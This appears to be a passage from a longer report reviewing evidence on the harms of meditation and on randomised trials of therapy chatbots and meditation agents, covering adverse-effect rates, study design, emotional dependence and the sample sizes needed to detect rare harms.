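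Haberlin and colleagues interviewed only 14 people, a Western group inclined to be sceptical of AI, and some of them presumably earn their living from work that an agent might take over. Teachers in Thailand or Japan, or meditators who can't find a teacher, might have wanted different rules. The researchers also did not test whether the rules reduce harm. A trial could test this by randomly assigning half the participants to a meditation agent that follows the rules and half to the same agent without them, then comparing how many people in each group develop lasting distress and how quickly they get help.

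## Does meditation cause harm or reveal distress that was already there?

How much supervision meditation needs depends partly on how often it harms people. Published estimates range from about 1% of meditators to about two thirds, according to *Does Meditation Come With Side Effects?*, an Association for Psychological Science article on the work of the psychologist Nicholas Van Dam. Differences in method explain much of this range. It is harder to establish whether meditation caused the harm, because many people start meditating when they are already anxious or depressed, and some of them would have got worse without it.

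### Why published rates differ

The lowest rates of adverse events come from counting only the most serious ones. *Prevalence of meditation-related adverse effects in a population-based sample* (Goldberg, Lam and colleagues, 2021) cites two reviews of randomised trials in which life-threatening events happened to no more than 2% of participants, and about as often in control groups as in meditation groups. One of the reviews found that more than 80% of trials made no statement about adverse effects, so nobody knows how many milder effects those trials missed.

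The highest rates come from asking people about a long list of experiences. Britton, Lindahl and colleagues (2021), in *Defining and Measuring Meditation-Related Adverse Effects in Mindfulness-Based Programs*, studied 96 people who had taken one of three versions of an eight-week course in mindfulness-based cognitive therapy, which combines meditation with techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy. An interviewer who had no part in the treatment asked each person about 44 possible experiences, including whether each had happened, whether meditation had caused it, how long it had lasted, how it had felt and how it had affected the person's life.

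In these interviews, 83% of people reported at least one side effect, counting pleasant ones. The rate was 58% for unpleasant effects, 37% for effects that interfered with the person's life, and 6% to 14% for lasting bad effects. A newspaper could accurately report any of these figures as the course's rate of side effects.

Britton's team also asked an open question about unexpected, unpleasant or challenging experiences. The resulting rate was 70% too low, according to Brown University's *Making mindfulness meditation more helpful* (2021). Some people don't report a bad reaction because they feel ashamed of it or want to please the instructor. Van Dam points out that others don't mention an experience because they don't know whether it counts as adverse.

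The measured rate of harm depends as much on how a study defines harm as on how it asks about it. Baer, Crane and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency of Self-reported Unpleasant Events and Harm in a Mindfulness-Based Program*, surveyed 84 schoolteachers and 74 university students after an eight-week mindfulness course. About two thirds reported unpleasant experiences, but only 2% to 7% said the course had left them worse off than if they had never taken it.

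These participants had all enrolled in courses. For their own survey, Goldberg and Lam's team recruited a sample roughly matched to the US population by age, sex and race, and asked who had ever tried meditation, "even just once". This included people who had given up, whom surveys of regular meditators miss. Of the 470 who had tried it, 434 answered questions about adverse effects. For *Incidence and Predictors of Meditation-Related Unusual Experiences and Adverse Effects* (2025), Van Dam, Targett and colleagues surveyed 886 US meditators, from beginners to the very experienced.

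The table compares these results with those of *Prevalence and Predictors of Self-Reported Adverse Experiences in Digital Meditation Training*, the 2026 study of the Healthy Minds Program app.

| Study | People | One general question | Checklist or interview | Impaired functioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britton and colleagues | 96 after a course | – | 58% | 37% |
| Goldberg and colleagues, 2021 | 434 who had ever meditated | 32.3% | 50.0% | 10.6% |
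| Van Dam and colleagues | 886 meditators | 31.4% | 58.4% or 78.3%, depending on the checklist | 9.1% |
| App study, students | 315 after two weeks | 27.9% | 65.4% | 6.7% |
| App study, adults | 396 after four weeks | 10.1% | 41.9% | 3% |

The two US surveys had very similar results on the general question and on impairment, although they sampled different people several years apart. Both covered a lifetime of practice, while the app study covered a few weeks. The rate of impairment in Britton's study is much higher, probably in part because the interviewer asked about the impact of each experience separately.

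A small change in wording may explain much of the gap between the two app samples. The researchers asked the students about "challenging, difficult, or distressing" experiences but asked the adults only about distressing ones, reasoning that harmless activities, such as learning an instrument, can also be challenging and difficult. Wording does not explain the whole gap, because the adults were also less anxious at the start and had a lower rate on the checklist.

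Checklists can count experiences that people enjoyed. In the adult sample, 166 people ticked at least one item, but only 73 of them (18% of the sample) rated any of those experiences as distressing. Greater sensitivity to sound, for example, was pleasant on average. The general question can miss distressing experiences. Only 40 adults answered yes to it, so at least 33 of the 73 must have answered no.

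Recruitment also affects the rates. Pauly, Bergmann and colleagues (2021), in *Prevalence, predictors and types of unpleasant and adverse effects of meditation*, surveyed 1,370 regular meditators. Of these, 22% reported particularly unpleasant experiences and 13% reported experiences that the researchers classed as adverse. Cebolla, Demarzo and colleagues (2017), in *Unwanted effects*, advertised their survey on websites about mindfulness and meditation research, and 25.4% of respondents reported unwanted effects. Such surveys miss people who stopped meditating because it upset them, but they may also attract people who have a bad experience to report, and nobody has measured which bias is larger.

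### What meditators report

In Goldberg and colleagues' 2021 survey, the most common effects were anxiety (27.0%), reliving a traumatic experience (25.8%) and heightened emotional sensitivity (22.8%). Feeling disconnected from everything and having trouble sleeping each affected about a fifth of people. Most of these effects lasted between a few days and a week. Sleep problems were the most likely to persist, lasting a year or more for 3.2% of those surveyed. Others reported headaches, bodily pain or difficulty thinking clearly.

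Dissociation is easy to overlook because it can be pleasant. Someone with severe anxiety may be relieved to feel nothing for an hour. But Brown University reports that dissociation tended to predict more serious and lasting impairment in Britton's interviews. Meditators often learn to accept an experience rather than treat it as a problem, and Britton concluded that this does not work for dissociation. A researcher who asked only about distress would miss some of these people, and so would an app that asked users to rate each session.

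Psychosis appears to be rare, but surveys of this size can't show how rare. If meditation triggered psychosis in one person in 5,000, a survey of 886 people would most likely include no cases. People are also unlikely to fill in a questionnaire during a psychotic episode. Clinical case reports and organisations such as Cheetah House can show that psychosis sometimes occurs after meditation, but not how often, because the number of people who meditated without trouble is unknown.

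In the 2021 survey, 88% of people who reported adverse effects were glad to have meditated, about the same share as among everyone surveyed. That is a good reason not to discourage meditation in general, but it does little to help the few who became seriously unwell. Five respondents (1.2%) reported impaired functioning for a month or more, and with so few cases the true rate could easily be half or twice that.

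### Two meanings of distress that was already there

Some people who panic after taking up meditation would have panicked anyway. Their panic is an adverse experience but not an adverse effect.

People sometimes describe two different kinds of case as meditation revealing distress that was already there. In one, a person panics while meditating but would have panicked anyway. In the other, a man's memories of an assault years ago return while a recording guides his attention through his body, and he would not have relived it that evening without the exercise. By the definitions used in this debate, the second man has suffered an adverse effect, because the practice set it off.

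Meditation could also change what people notice. In *First, do no harm* (2021), researchers repeatedly asked people about their experiences during a course of mindfulness training and in daily life. Some seemed worse off in daily life afterwards, but momentary bad reactions to meditating did not explain this. The researchers speculated that the training had made people more aware of their inner states. If so, a person could report more bad moods after a course without having more of them. But noticing a low mood more often can itself be distressing, particularly for someone who is depressed.

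### The Healthy Minds app study

The 2026 app study examined whether meditation causes the experiences that app users blame on it, using data from two trials of the same app. In the first, 351 students with symptoms of anxiety or depression used the app for two weeks in spring 2021. In the second, 530 distressed adults from all 50 US states used it for four weeks in 2024. Both trials excluded experienced meditators. The second also excluded people with a history of psychosis or mania and people with serious alcohol or drug problems.

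Most of the harm people reported was mild and brief. Of the 21 students who said meditation had impaired their functioning, 14 said the impairment lasted a day or less. Across both samples, 8 of 711 people reported moderate or severe impairment, and 4 reported impairment lasting more than a week. These figures exclude people who did not finish the survey. If all of them had adverse experiences, which is very unlikely, the rates of adverse experiences would rise from 27.9% to 35.3% among students and from 10.1% to 32.8% among adults.

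The researchers then compared people who had meditated more with people who had meditated little or not at all. In the adult trial, payment did not depend on using the app, and 16 people listened only to its lessons. Another 31 did only the introductory meditation, which took about five minutes. Neither adverse experiences nor worsening depression or anxiety was significantly more common among those who had meditated more. *Prevalence and Predictors of Self-Reported Adverse Experiences in Digital Meditation Training* concludes that meditation did not cause the experiences.

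That conclusion is too strong. Even counting everyone who did only the five-minute introduction, the comparison group had just 47 people. At the overall rate of 10.1%, about five of them would have reported distressing experiences. Five in 47 is compatible with a true rate of about 5% to 23%. If meditation had doubled the risk from 5% to 10%, a comparison of this size would have had less than a one-in-three chance of detecting the difference. The checklist gives a somewhat better comparison because far more people ticked an item, but a rate of about 42% among 47 people still has a margin of error of around 14 percentage points.

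The people in the comparison group had also chosen not to meditate, so they may have differed from the meditators from the start. Some may have been too distressed to practise. One of the 31 might have found the introduction frightening and stopped there, and her distress would then count towards the rate without meditation even though meditation had caused it. Such cases would hide a real effect. Others may have felt well and seen no need to practise, which could make meditation look more harmful than it is. The data can't show which kind of person was more common.

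The people who did meditate didn't do much of it either. The adults averaged 1.27 hours over four weeks, or less than three minutes a day. Comparing so little meditation with almost none can't show what happens to someone who practises for half an hour every day. Also, the general question was about distress that seemed to come from using the app, so someone upset by a lesson about the self could truthfully have answered yes without meditating.

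The study does support the more modest conclusion that people's own explanations are weak evidence of cause. Some people who had meditated little or not at all still ticked symptoms on a checklist that asked what had happened as a result of meditation. This counts against taking any survey in the table literally, including Britton's. The researchers acknowledge that the study had no control group and so could not test whether meditation caused the experiences.

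Both sides of this dispute have financial interests. Richard Davidson, who co-wrote the app study, founded the nonprofit organisation behind the app, while Britton's organisation sells training in handling meditators' difficulties. Davidson and Britton also worked together on the 2021 survey, so its rates come from researchers on both sides.

### Randomised comparisons

Random assignment removes self-selection. In *Adverse Experiences in Brief Meditation Practices*, Simonsson, Jiwani and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 5,049 adults in the United States and Britain to listen to a recorded meditation or use the internet as they normally would, for five or ten minutes. The recordings, from the Healthy Minds app, taught mindfulness, self-compassion or gratitude. The researchers then asked participants whether they had had a distressing experience during the task, and compared their mood before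 and after it.

Overall, 4.1% of participants reported a distressing experience. The odds ratio for meditators compared with internet users was 1.05 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.47), where 1 means no difference. If 4% of the internet users were distressed, the true rate among meditators could plausibly be about 3% to 6%. Meditators were less likely to end up in a clearly worse mood (odds ratio 0.63). The three types of meditation did not differ significantly.

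This is much better evidence about cause than the comparison in the app study, and it makes a large risk from a single short recording unlikely. But the researchers did not monitor what the control group did online, and some people may have spent the ten minutes reading about a war. Meditation could therefore be more upsetting than sitting quietly, even if it was no more upsetting than what the control group did. The researchers also did not follow up, so they could not detect a sleepless night or a memory that returned the next day.

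People assigned to ten minutes were more likely to report distress than people assigned to five (odds ratio 1.42). Simonsson and colleagues suggest that a higher dose of meditation may increase the risk. But this comparison includes both the meditators and the internet users, and the effect of length did not differ significantly between the two groups. A longer task of any kind gives people more time to have an upsetting thought.

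Three other trials, all of digital training, lasted long enough to measure changes in depression and anxiety. Two tested the Healthy Minds app, with 343 and 662 participants. The third, *Digital Well-Being Training With Health Care Professionals* (Hirshberg, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), tested a programme that combined live sessions with material people could use at any time, with 2,315 health workers in Mexico. In all three, symptoms were less likely to worsen in the group assigned to the training than in the group on a waitlist. Goldberg and colleagues cite an earlier study of more than 2,000 people who took a standard eight-week mindfulness course, which found that harm was no more common among them than among people on a waitlist.

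In these programmes, the average distressed person was less likely to get worse with the training than while waiting for it. Some of the difference might come from the disappointment of waiting, though researchers still debate that effect. The trials also did not measure specific experiences such as dissociation, and a person's depression score can improve even if they are having nightmares. Brown University notes that many of the people with adverse effects in Britton's study also became less depressed.

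Meditation can harm some people even if it lowers the overall rate at which people get worse. Imagine 1,000 people, of whom 150 would get worse without meditation. If meditation prevents 60 of those cases and causes 10 new ones, 100 people get worse. Researchers running a trial would correctly find that meditation reduced the risk from 15% to 10%, but they could not tell which 10 people it had hurt. They would need to find out what those people had in common before an app could screen for them.

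### Risk factors

People with more adverse childhood experiences, such as abuse or violence at home, reported more adverse effects in the 2021 survey. The correlation was 0.19, so childhood adversity accounted for about 4% of the variation in reported adverse effects.

*Childhood trauma and subclinical PTSD symptoms predict adverse effects and worse outcomes* (Canby, Cosby and colleagues, 2025) examined two trials of meditation courses for people with depression. In the smaller trial, researchers assigned 52 people to a course or a waitlist. People with more childhood trauma did worse in both groups, so meditation does not fully explain the link between trauma and poor outcomes. In the other trial, 104 people took one of three meditation courses. Those with more childhood trauma, or with symptoms of post-traumatic stress too mild for a diagnosis, were more likely to have lasting adverse effects.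 But everyone in that trial meditated, so it can't show how these people would have fared without a course.

A rule that barred everyone with childhood trauma from meditating could deprive some of them of a useful treatment. Canby and colleagues describe earlier trials in people who had recovered from depression, in which mindfulness-based cognitive therapy prevented relapse better in those with more childhood trauma. The risk may therefore depend on whether someone is currently depressed. Trauma looks more like a reason to ask further questions and adapt the practice than a reason to rule out meditation.

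Current distress is another common risk factor. In the student sample of the app study, people who began with more anxiety or depression reported more adverse experiences, but this was not consistent among the adults. Loneliness predicted adverse experiences in both samples. Van Dam and colleagues found higher rates among people with psychological distress or unusual beliefs, and among those who had been on a meditation retreat. Pauly and colleagues found more unpleasant experiences among people with an existing mental illness. These links could all arise because distressed people have more bad experiences whatever they are doing.

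There is little evidence on whether learning meditation from an app increases the risk of harm. In the 2021 survey, people who first encountered meditation through a smartphone app were more likely to report impairment, including impairment that lasted more than a day. But only 17 people had started that way, so three or four unusual cases could have produced the result. The 199 people who had ever used an app showed no increase in risk. In an interview with Tricycle, Simon Goldberg urged further study but stressed that the finding was based on very few people. The waitlist trials do not suggest that meditation apps generally make people worse.

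In the 2021 survey, people who practised more also reported more adverse effects, though the link was weak. Longer practice might cause more harm, but it also gives people more time to have a bad experience, and some teachers tell students in difficulty to meditate more. The app study found no such link among students, who averaged 3.76 hours of practice, but Britton's team found one among people who averaged more than 32 hours during an eight-week course.

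Real risk factors may still be of limited use for screening. Simonsson's team built a statistical model that predicted distress from what people had reported before the task. Given one person who became distressed and one who didn't, it would rank the distressed person as higher risk 73% of the time. Such a model might identify half of the people who become distressed by flagging the riskiest fifth of users. Among 1,000 users, 41 would become distressed. The model would flag 200 users, but only about 20 of them would become distressed.

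The model's strongest predictors included low mood, anxiety, experience of discrimination, being transgender and being Black. Because the data included internet users, these factors predict who becomes distressed during a short online task, not specifically who reacts badly to meditation. An app that used them to turn people away would exclude many who would have been fine, partly on the basis of race.

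### From recordings and courses to agents

None of these studies tested a meditation agent. Britton, Baer and Canby studied courses, while the app study and Simonsson's trial used fixed recordings. Their findings about people's reactions probably apply to agents too. If attending to the breath makes someone panic, it probably matters little whether a teacher, a recording or a language model suggested it. An agent's developer should therefore expect anxiety, returning memories and dissociation among its users, and expect them more often among people who were already distressed.

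The reassuring results apply less well to AI agents. The recordings in Simonsson's trial did not adapt to how people felt, and they ended after five or ten minutes. An agent can extend a session, introduce a new practice or advise a frightened user, and no study of recordings can measure the effects of these actions.

Meditation agents could also lead people to practise intensively without a teacher who knows them, which nobody has studied. The people in Canby's larger trial had three-hour classes every week, a day-long retreat and 45 minutes of homework a day, along with a teacher and a group. App users had neither, but most meditated very little. An agent that kept users interested might get them to practise as much as people on a course do.

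Developers can use the research on measurement to decide what an agent should ask. Questions about sleep, panic and feeling unreal will catch more bad reactions than "How was your meditation?", which will miss most of them. An agent can ask these questions privately after every session, which few teachers do. But in Britton's study the interviewer was not involved in the treatment, partly because people are reluctant to tell a teacher that the teaching has hurt them. Users may feel the same about an agent they like, so someone independent of the product should also ask them.

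To find out whether adaptive guidance causes harm, researchers could randomly assign people to an agent, to recordings of the same practices or to no meditation. Comparing the agent with the recordings would show the effect of adapting the guidance, and comparing the recordings with no meditation would show the effect of the practice itself. The trial would need about 2,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in serious impairment from 1% to 2%. It would also have to follow up people who stopped using the product, since some might have stopped because it harmed them.

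## What trials show about benefit and what they leave unknown about safety

Researchers have tested therapy agents more thoroughly than meditation agents, and have mostly set out to measure benefit. They tested scripted chatbots first. In the earliest randomised trial, college students used Woebot for two weeks while a comparison group received only information. Depression fell more in the Woebot group but anxiety did not, according to *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*.

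Woebot users ended up about 0.44 standard deviations less depressed than the comparison group (*d* = 0.44). If scores follow a bell curve, the average user was less depressed than about 67% of that group. But Woebot was largely scripted, so the result may not hold for agents that generate their replies.

### Therabot

*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025) reports a Dartmouth study that the college calls the first clinical trial of a generative therapy chatbot. The researchers used online advertisements to recruit 210 adults who had major depressive disorder, generalised anxiety disorder or a high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned 106 to the chatbot, Therabot, and 104 to a waitlist. For four weeks the app prompted its users every day to write to it, and for another four they could use it without prompts.

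Symptoms fell significantly more with Therabot than on the waitlist in all three diagnostic groups, at both four and eight weeks. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) gives average reductions among Therabot users of 51% for depression, 31% for anxiety and 19% for concerns about weight and body image. These percentages are changes from users' own scores at the start. Depression often lifts without treatment, so Therabot probably caused only part of the 51% reduction.

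On average, users spent about six hours with Therabot and sent it 260 messages. On a standard questionnaire about trust and cooperation with a therapist, they rated it about as highly as outpatients rate human therapists. Some wrote to it in the middle of the night. Nicholas Jacobson, the senior author, had not expected people to "almost treat the software like a friend".

Jacobson also compared the results to those of the best outpatient cognitive therapy. But nobody in the trial was assigned to a therapist, so he was comparing Therabot's users with patients in other studies, who may have differed in many ways. And because the control group was a waitlist, the trial can't separate the effect of the therapy from that of attention and hope. Heinz and colleagues call for a trial with an active control and a comparison with the same amount of human therapy.

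Staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply, such as medical advice. Users sent roughly 26,000 messages, and staff made about one correction for every 2,000 messages, or one for every eight users. A service with 100,000 similar users would need about 14,000 safety interventions over the same period.

The trial therefore tested an agent supported by a clinical team, and its results don't show how the 106 users would have fared with the software alone. Michael Heinz, the first author, said that "no generative AI agent is ready to operate fully autonomously" in mental health. Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) repeats the researchers' warning that such software can endanger users in a crisis if no clinician oversees it.

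### Kai and group therapy

In a larger trial, reported in *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues randomised 995 distressed university students in Israel in 2025 to three groups. One group used Kai, an agent that works inside messaging apps such as WhatsApp, for 12 weeks. Another attended weekly 90-minute group therapy with a clinical psychologist, and a third was on a waitlist. After 12 weeks, anxiety had improved by about two points more in the Kai group than in either of the other groups, on a 21-point scale.

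*Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives fuller results for 977 students, apparently from the same trial. The students' average anxiety scores show where the two points came from.

| Group | At the start | After 12 weeks | Three months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kai | 7.22 | 6.31 | 6.18 |
| Group therapy | 7.47 | 8.65 | 8.53 |
| Waitlist | 7.50 | 8.66 | 8.78 |

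More than half of Kai's advantage came from the other students getting worse, and the average Kai user improved by less than one point. Kai may have protected its users during a stressful few months in a country with chronic exposure to conflict, which would still be a benefit.

Kai's advantage over group therapy on anxiety is also less impressive than it sounds, because the therapy did no better than the waitlist. The therapy groups had about 20 members each, which left little time for any one student. Group therapy did reduce depression relative to the waitlist, but Kai was not clearly better than group therapy at doing so. Neither treatment had a detectable effect on post-traumatic stress.

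The follow-up is a strength, since many chatbot trials end when the treatment does. Kai's advantage on anxiety lasted for three months, although only 64% of the students were still responding by then. All the outcomes were self-reported by students who knew which treatment they had received.

ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) reports no serious adverse events. Distress rose briefly in 4 of 336 users of Kai, the AI agent, and in 5 of 331 people in group therapy. But the researchers excluded students with psychosis, acute suicidality or a severe psychiatric condition, as well as anyone already in treatment. Licensed clinicians also reviewed worrying conversations in real time. The investigators thought Kai was best suited to early intervention or to use alongside other care, according to Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce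 Anxiety in Young Adults*.

### ChatGPT as the control, and three results near zero

An agent may help people for reasons that have little to do with its therapeutic method. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) compared the app ChatMind with ChatGPT and with no treatment in 147 adults over three weeks. ChatMind delivers solution-focused therapy, a brief method built around small practical steps. The researchers told the ChatGPT group to talk to it as if it were an AI therapist.

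Both chatbot groups did better than the untreated group on one depression questionnaire (*d* = 0.47 for ChatMind and 0.44 for ChatGPT). Neither did significantly better than the untreated group on a second depression questionnaire or on measures of anxiety and wellbeing. ChatMind did not significantly outperform ChatGPT on any measure.

The trial had 44 people using ChatMind and 60 using ChatGPT, so the researchers could easily have missed a modest difference. ChatMind's users were also less likely to complete all nine sessions (39%, compared with 62% of the ChatGPT group). Still, a company that says its therapeutic design makes its product better than an ordinary chatbot needs this kind of trial, because comparing the product with a waitlist can't test that claim. The result also poses a problem for any device rules that would cover ChatMind but not ChatGPT.

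*AI Versus Human-Delivered Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety Symptoms* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) randomised 90 young adults with anxiety into three groups of 30. One group talked with a chatbot that ran on GPT-3.5, one talked with trained student counsellors, and one received no treatment. To control for users' expectations, the researchers deceived the group with human counsellors by telling them, like the chatbot group, that they were talking with AI.

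Anxiety fell in both treated groups over four weeks, but in the main analysis neither group did significantly better than the untreated group. Without that comparison, both treatments might have appeared successful, which shows why improvement among users is weak evidence that a treatment works. Participants with a human counsellor said they had benefited more, even though they believed the counsellor was software. The trial is poor evidence that current agents fail, because it was small and exploratory and used GPT-3.5, which was far weaker than the models of 2026.

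*Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent* describes a London trial in which researchers offered Wysa, a mental health chatbot, to patients who had asked for treatment and were on a National Health Service waiting list for talking therapy. Over 12 weeks, average depression scores changed by 2.62 points with Wysa and 2.59 without it. Only 76 people entered the trial and 30 of them dropped out, so the estimate of Wysa's effect is very imprecise. Of the 625 patients invited, 99 agreed to take part. People who volunteer to talk to a chatbot are probably more likely than other patients to benefit from it, so every trial here may overstate the benefit to patients in general.

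### Pooled results

A meta-analysis combines the results of many trials, which helps when most of them are small. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* pools ten studies of depression with 1,301 participants and finds a moderate benefit (*d* = 0.40, 95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.62). For anxiety, eight studies with 1,161 participants show almost no benefit (*d* = 0.03), and their results vary no more than expected by chance. The Kai trial was presumably not included, because its large effect on anxiety would have stood out. The difference between its result and the eight null ones is a reason to repeat the trial in another country.

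Pooled figures can also hide differences between technologies. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress* covers trials in adolescents and young adults and finds a similar overall benefit for depression. The most reliable results came from chatbots that choose their replies from a stored set. Generative chatbots may have had a large effect, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect. A company that sells a generative chatbot can't fairly cite the overall average as evidence for its product.

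The trials also differ in length and in what they compare the chatbot with. *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*, a review of research on students, lists treatments lasting from about 7 days to 16 weeks and controls including waitlists, reading material and other chatbots. An average across such trials doesn't show how much a particular patient would benefit. The evidence is strongest for a short-term reduction in mild to moderate depression compared with no treatment.

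### Rated competence and recovery

Limbic, the company behind the Unpacked phone service, has tested how well its software conducts a therapy session. In *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions* (Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues, 2026), 227 people took part in live, unscripted sessions. Each talked with a licensed human therapist, an ordinary language model such as GPT-4 or Claude, or one of the same models inside Limbic's clinical control layer, which guides the model's therapeutic reasoning. Twenty-two clinicians then rated anonymised transcripts without knowing who or what had conducted each session.

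Models with Limbic's layer scored 43% higher on average than the same kind of model without it on the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, a standard measure of how competently someone delivers cognitive behavioural therapy. They also scored higher than the human therapists. The layer helped all four models that the company tried. This is evidence that what a developer builds around a model can matter a great deal, and it supports the FDA's idea of testing the finished product.

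The clinicians used the scale to judge whether the therapist, human or not, structured the session well, asked good questions and helped the client examine a belief. A high score does not show that the client recovered. Even after an excellent session, a client may not improve because they never try the exercise at home, need medication or have a problem that the therapy doesn't suit. One session is also too short to show whether someone's depression has lifted. Language models are especially good at producing text that readers judge to be competent, so a scale that works well for ranking trainee therapists may overrate the models.

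The study contains a hint of this. Clinicians who read the transcripts rated Limbic's agents above the human therapists, but the people in the conversations gave the two statistically indistinguishable ratings.

Limbic also compared recovery rates among 8,920 users of its app. About 52% of those with the most exposure to the control layer recovered, compared with 33% of those with less. Nobody assigned these users to more or less exposure. The layer operates mostly during structured therapy sessions, so users with high exposure had done more structured therapy, and they may have been more motivated or less ill at the start. Some users were also seeing a human therapist through the NHS. The 19-point gap could therefore have arisen even if the control layer had no effect on recovery.

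### A meditation agent

Research on MindfulAgents, which writes sessions from expert templates, is at a much earlier stage. Wu and colleagues first tried it in a laboratory with 13 people, who felt less stressed and more engaged during the sessions. They then ran a four-week study with 62 people in daily life. Those who used MindfulAgents kept up their practice more than the comparison group and scored higher on a measure of mindfulness.

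None of these headline results measures harm. A checklist of adverse experiences, like those used on meditation courses, would have added only a little with so few people. If half of the 62 participants used the agent and none had a serious reaction, the true rate of serious reactions could still be almost 10%.

Greater engagement is not always a good sign. Wu and colleagues cite an estimate that people need about 160 hours of lifetime practice for a clinically significant improvement in distress. Ten minutes a day in a four-week study adds up to less than five hours. An agent that kept people practising for the other 155 hours might help them a lot, but it would also expose them to the unstudied risks of practising that much without a teacher.

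### Loneliness and dependence

People can come to rely on a chatbot even if each conversation is harmless. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, studied this in 981 adults who used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The team came from MIT and OpenAI, so OpenAI was helping to test its own product. The researchers assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice, making nine groups.

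Loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, but people also socialised slightly less. Every group used ChatGPT, so the season or the holidays could explain these changes, as the researchers point out. People who spent more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and socialising less than lighter users, even after the researchers adjusted for starting scores. At equal usage, people assigned to the voice versions were less lonely and dependent than those assigned to text, but this advantage disappeared among heavy users. Adjusting for usage weakens this comparison because people talked for longer with the voice versions, so the adjustment partly undoes the random assignment.

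In the Kai trial, heavier users had larger reductions in anxiety, which suggests the opposite conclusion about heavy use. Neither result establishes cause, because neither team assigned anyone to heavy or light use. The loneliest Kai users spent about 124 minutes a week with it and the least lonely about 61, so loneliness may lead people to use chatbots more. People may also write more to an agent because it is already helping them. Researchers could better test the effect of heavy use by randomly assigning some users a daily time limit.

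*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) randomised the chatbot's personality instead. Researchers from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute altered the internal calculations of an open model to make five versions, from cold and formal to very warm, that were more or less inclined to seek a relationship with the user. They randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one version and to conversations about either personal matters or politics. Participants talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

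In the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. But users grew more attached to the warm versions. They felt sadder when their conversations ended than users of the cold versions did, by about 6 points on average, and this sadness grew over the month. Their emotional and social health was no better than that of people who used the cold versions. Those who discussed personal matters ended with very slightly worse emotional health (0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics.

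The researchers looked closely at people who missed the chatbot more and more while liking it less, which they regard as a possible sign of dependence. About 23% of participants showed this pattern. One extra person developed it for every 23 people given a warm chatbot instead of a cold one. When the warm chatbot also discussed personal matters, there was one extra case for every 11 people, or about nine per 100. The pattern was found in questionnaire answers and is not an illness, and most of the people who showed it may have forgotten the chatbot within a week. But because participants were randomly assigned, this is the best evidence so far that a design choice can increase attachment without improving wellbeing.

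This also matters for training, because developers often rely on people's ratings of single conversations, when a warm chatbot has its largest advantage. The version that people in the study found most appealing and became most attached to was moderately warm, and typical models released in 2025 were already close to that level of warmth. A one-session safety test would miss the change over the following weeks.

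None of this shows that chatbots are unusually habit-forming. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a three-week trial that compared the companion chatbot Replika with an activity without AI. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises what appears to be the same trial, in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the chatbot. Without this comparison, researchers might have taken any continued chatting as a sign of addiction.

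Trials of three or four weeks may be too short to show whether users become isolated. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship with the chatbot predicted lower wellbeing, apparently because people spent less time with other humans. The researchers adjusted statistically for the 63% who did not return, but such adjustments depend on assumptions about why people left. As with heavy use of ChatGPT, people may have turned to the chatbot because their social lives were already shrinking.

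### How many users it takes to rule out a rare harm

All of these studies are too small to rule out rare but serious harm, and the calculation that shows it is short. Let *p* be the true rate of some harm, such as a manic episode that the agent set off. The chance that one user escapes it is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all *n* users in a trial escape it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Researchers conventionally rule out a rate if it would have produced a result like theirs less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they can't rule out is therefore the one at which

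(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which is known as the rule of three. If none of Therabot's 106 users had a manic episode, the true rate could still be 3/106, or about 2.8%.

The same formula shows how many users a trial needs. A single case raises the number considerably.

| Rate to rule out | Users needed if nobody is harmed | Users needed if one person is harmed |
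|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |

Combining trials still leaves the rate of serious harm uncertain. The groups that used Therabot, Kai, ChatMind and Huang's chatbot add up to 516 people. Even if none of them had come to serious harm, the true rate could be about one in 170. At that rate, a product with a million users would seriously harm nearly 6,000 of them. Combining the trials also assumes that the products are equally safe, which is unlikely.

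A trial shows the risk of harm only for the weeks it lasts. If 3,000 people use an agent for four weeks and nobody is harmed, the risk over four weeks is probably below one in 1,000. But a year contains 13 four-week periods, and if the risk stayed the same in each, the yearly risk could be as high as 13 in 1,000.

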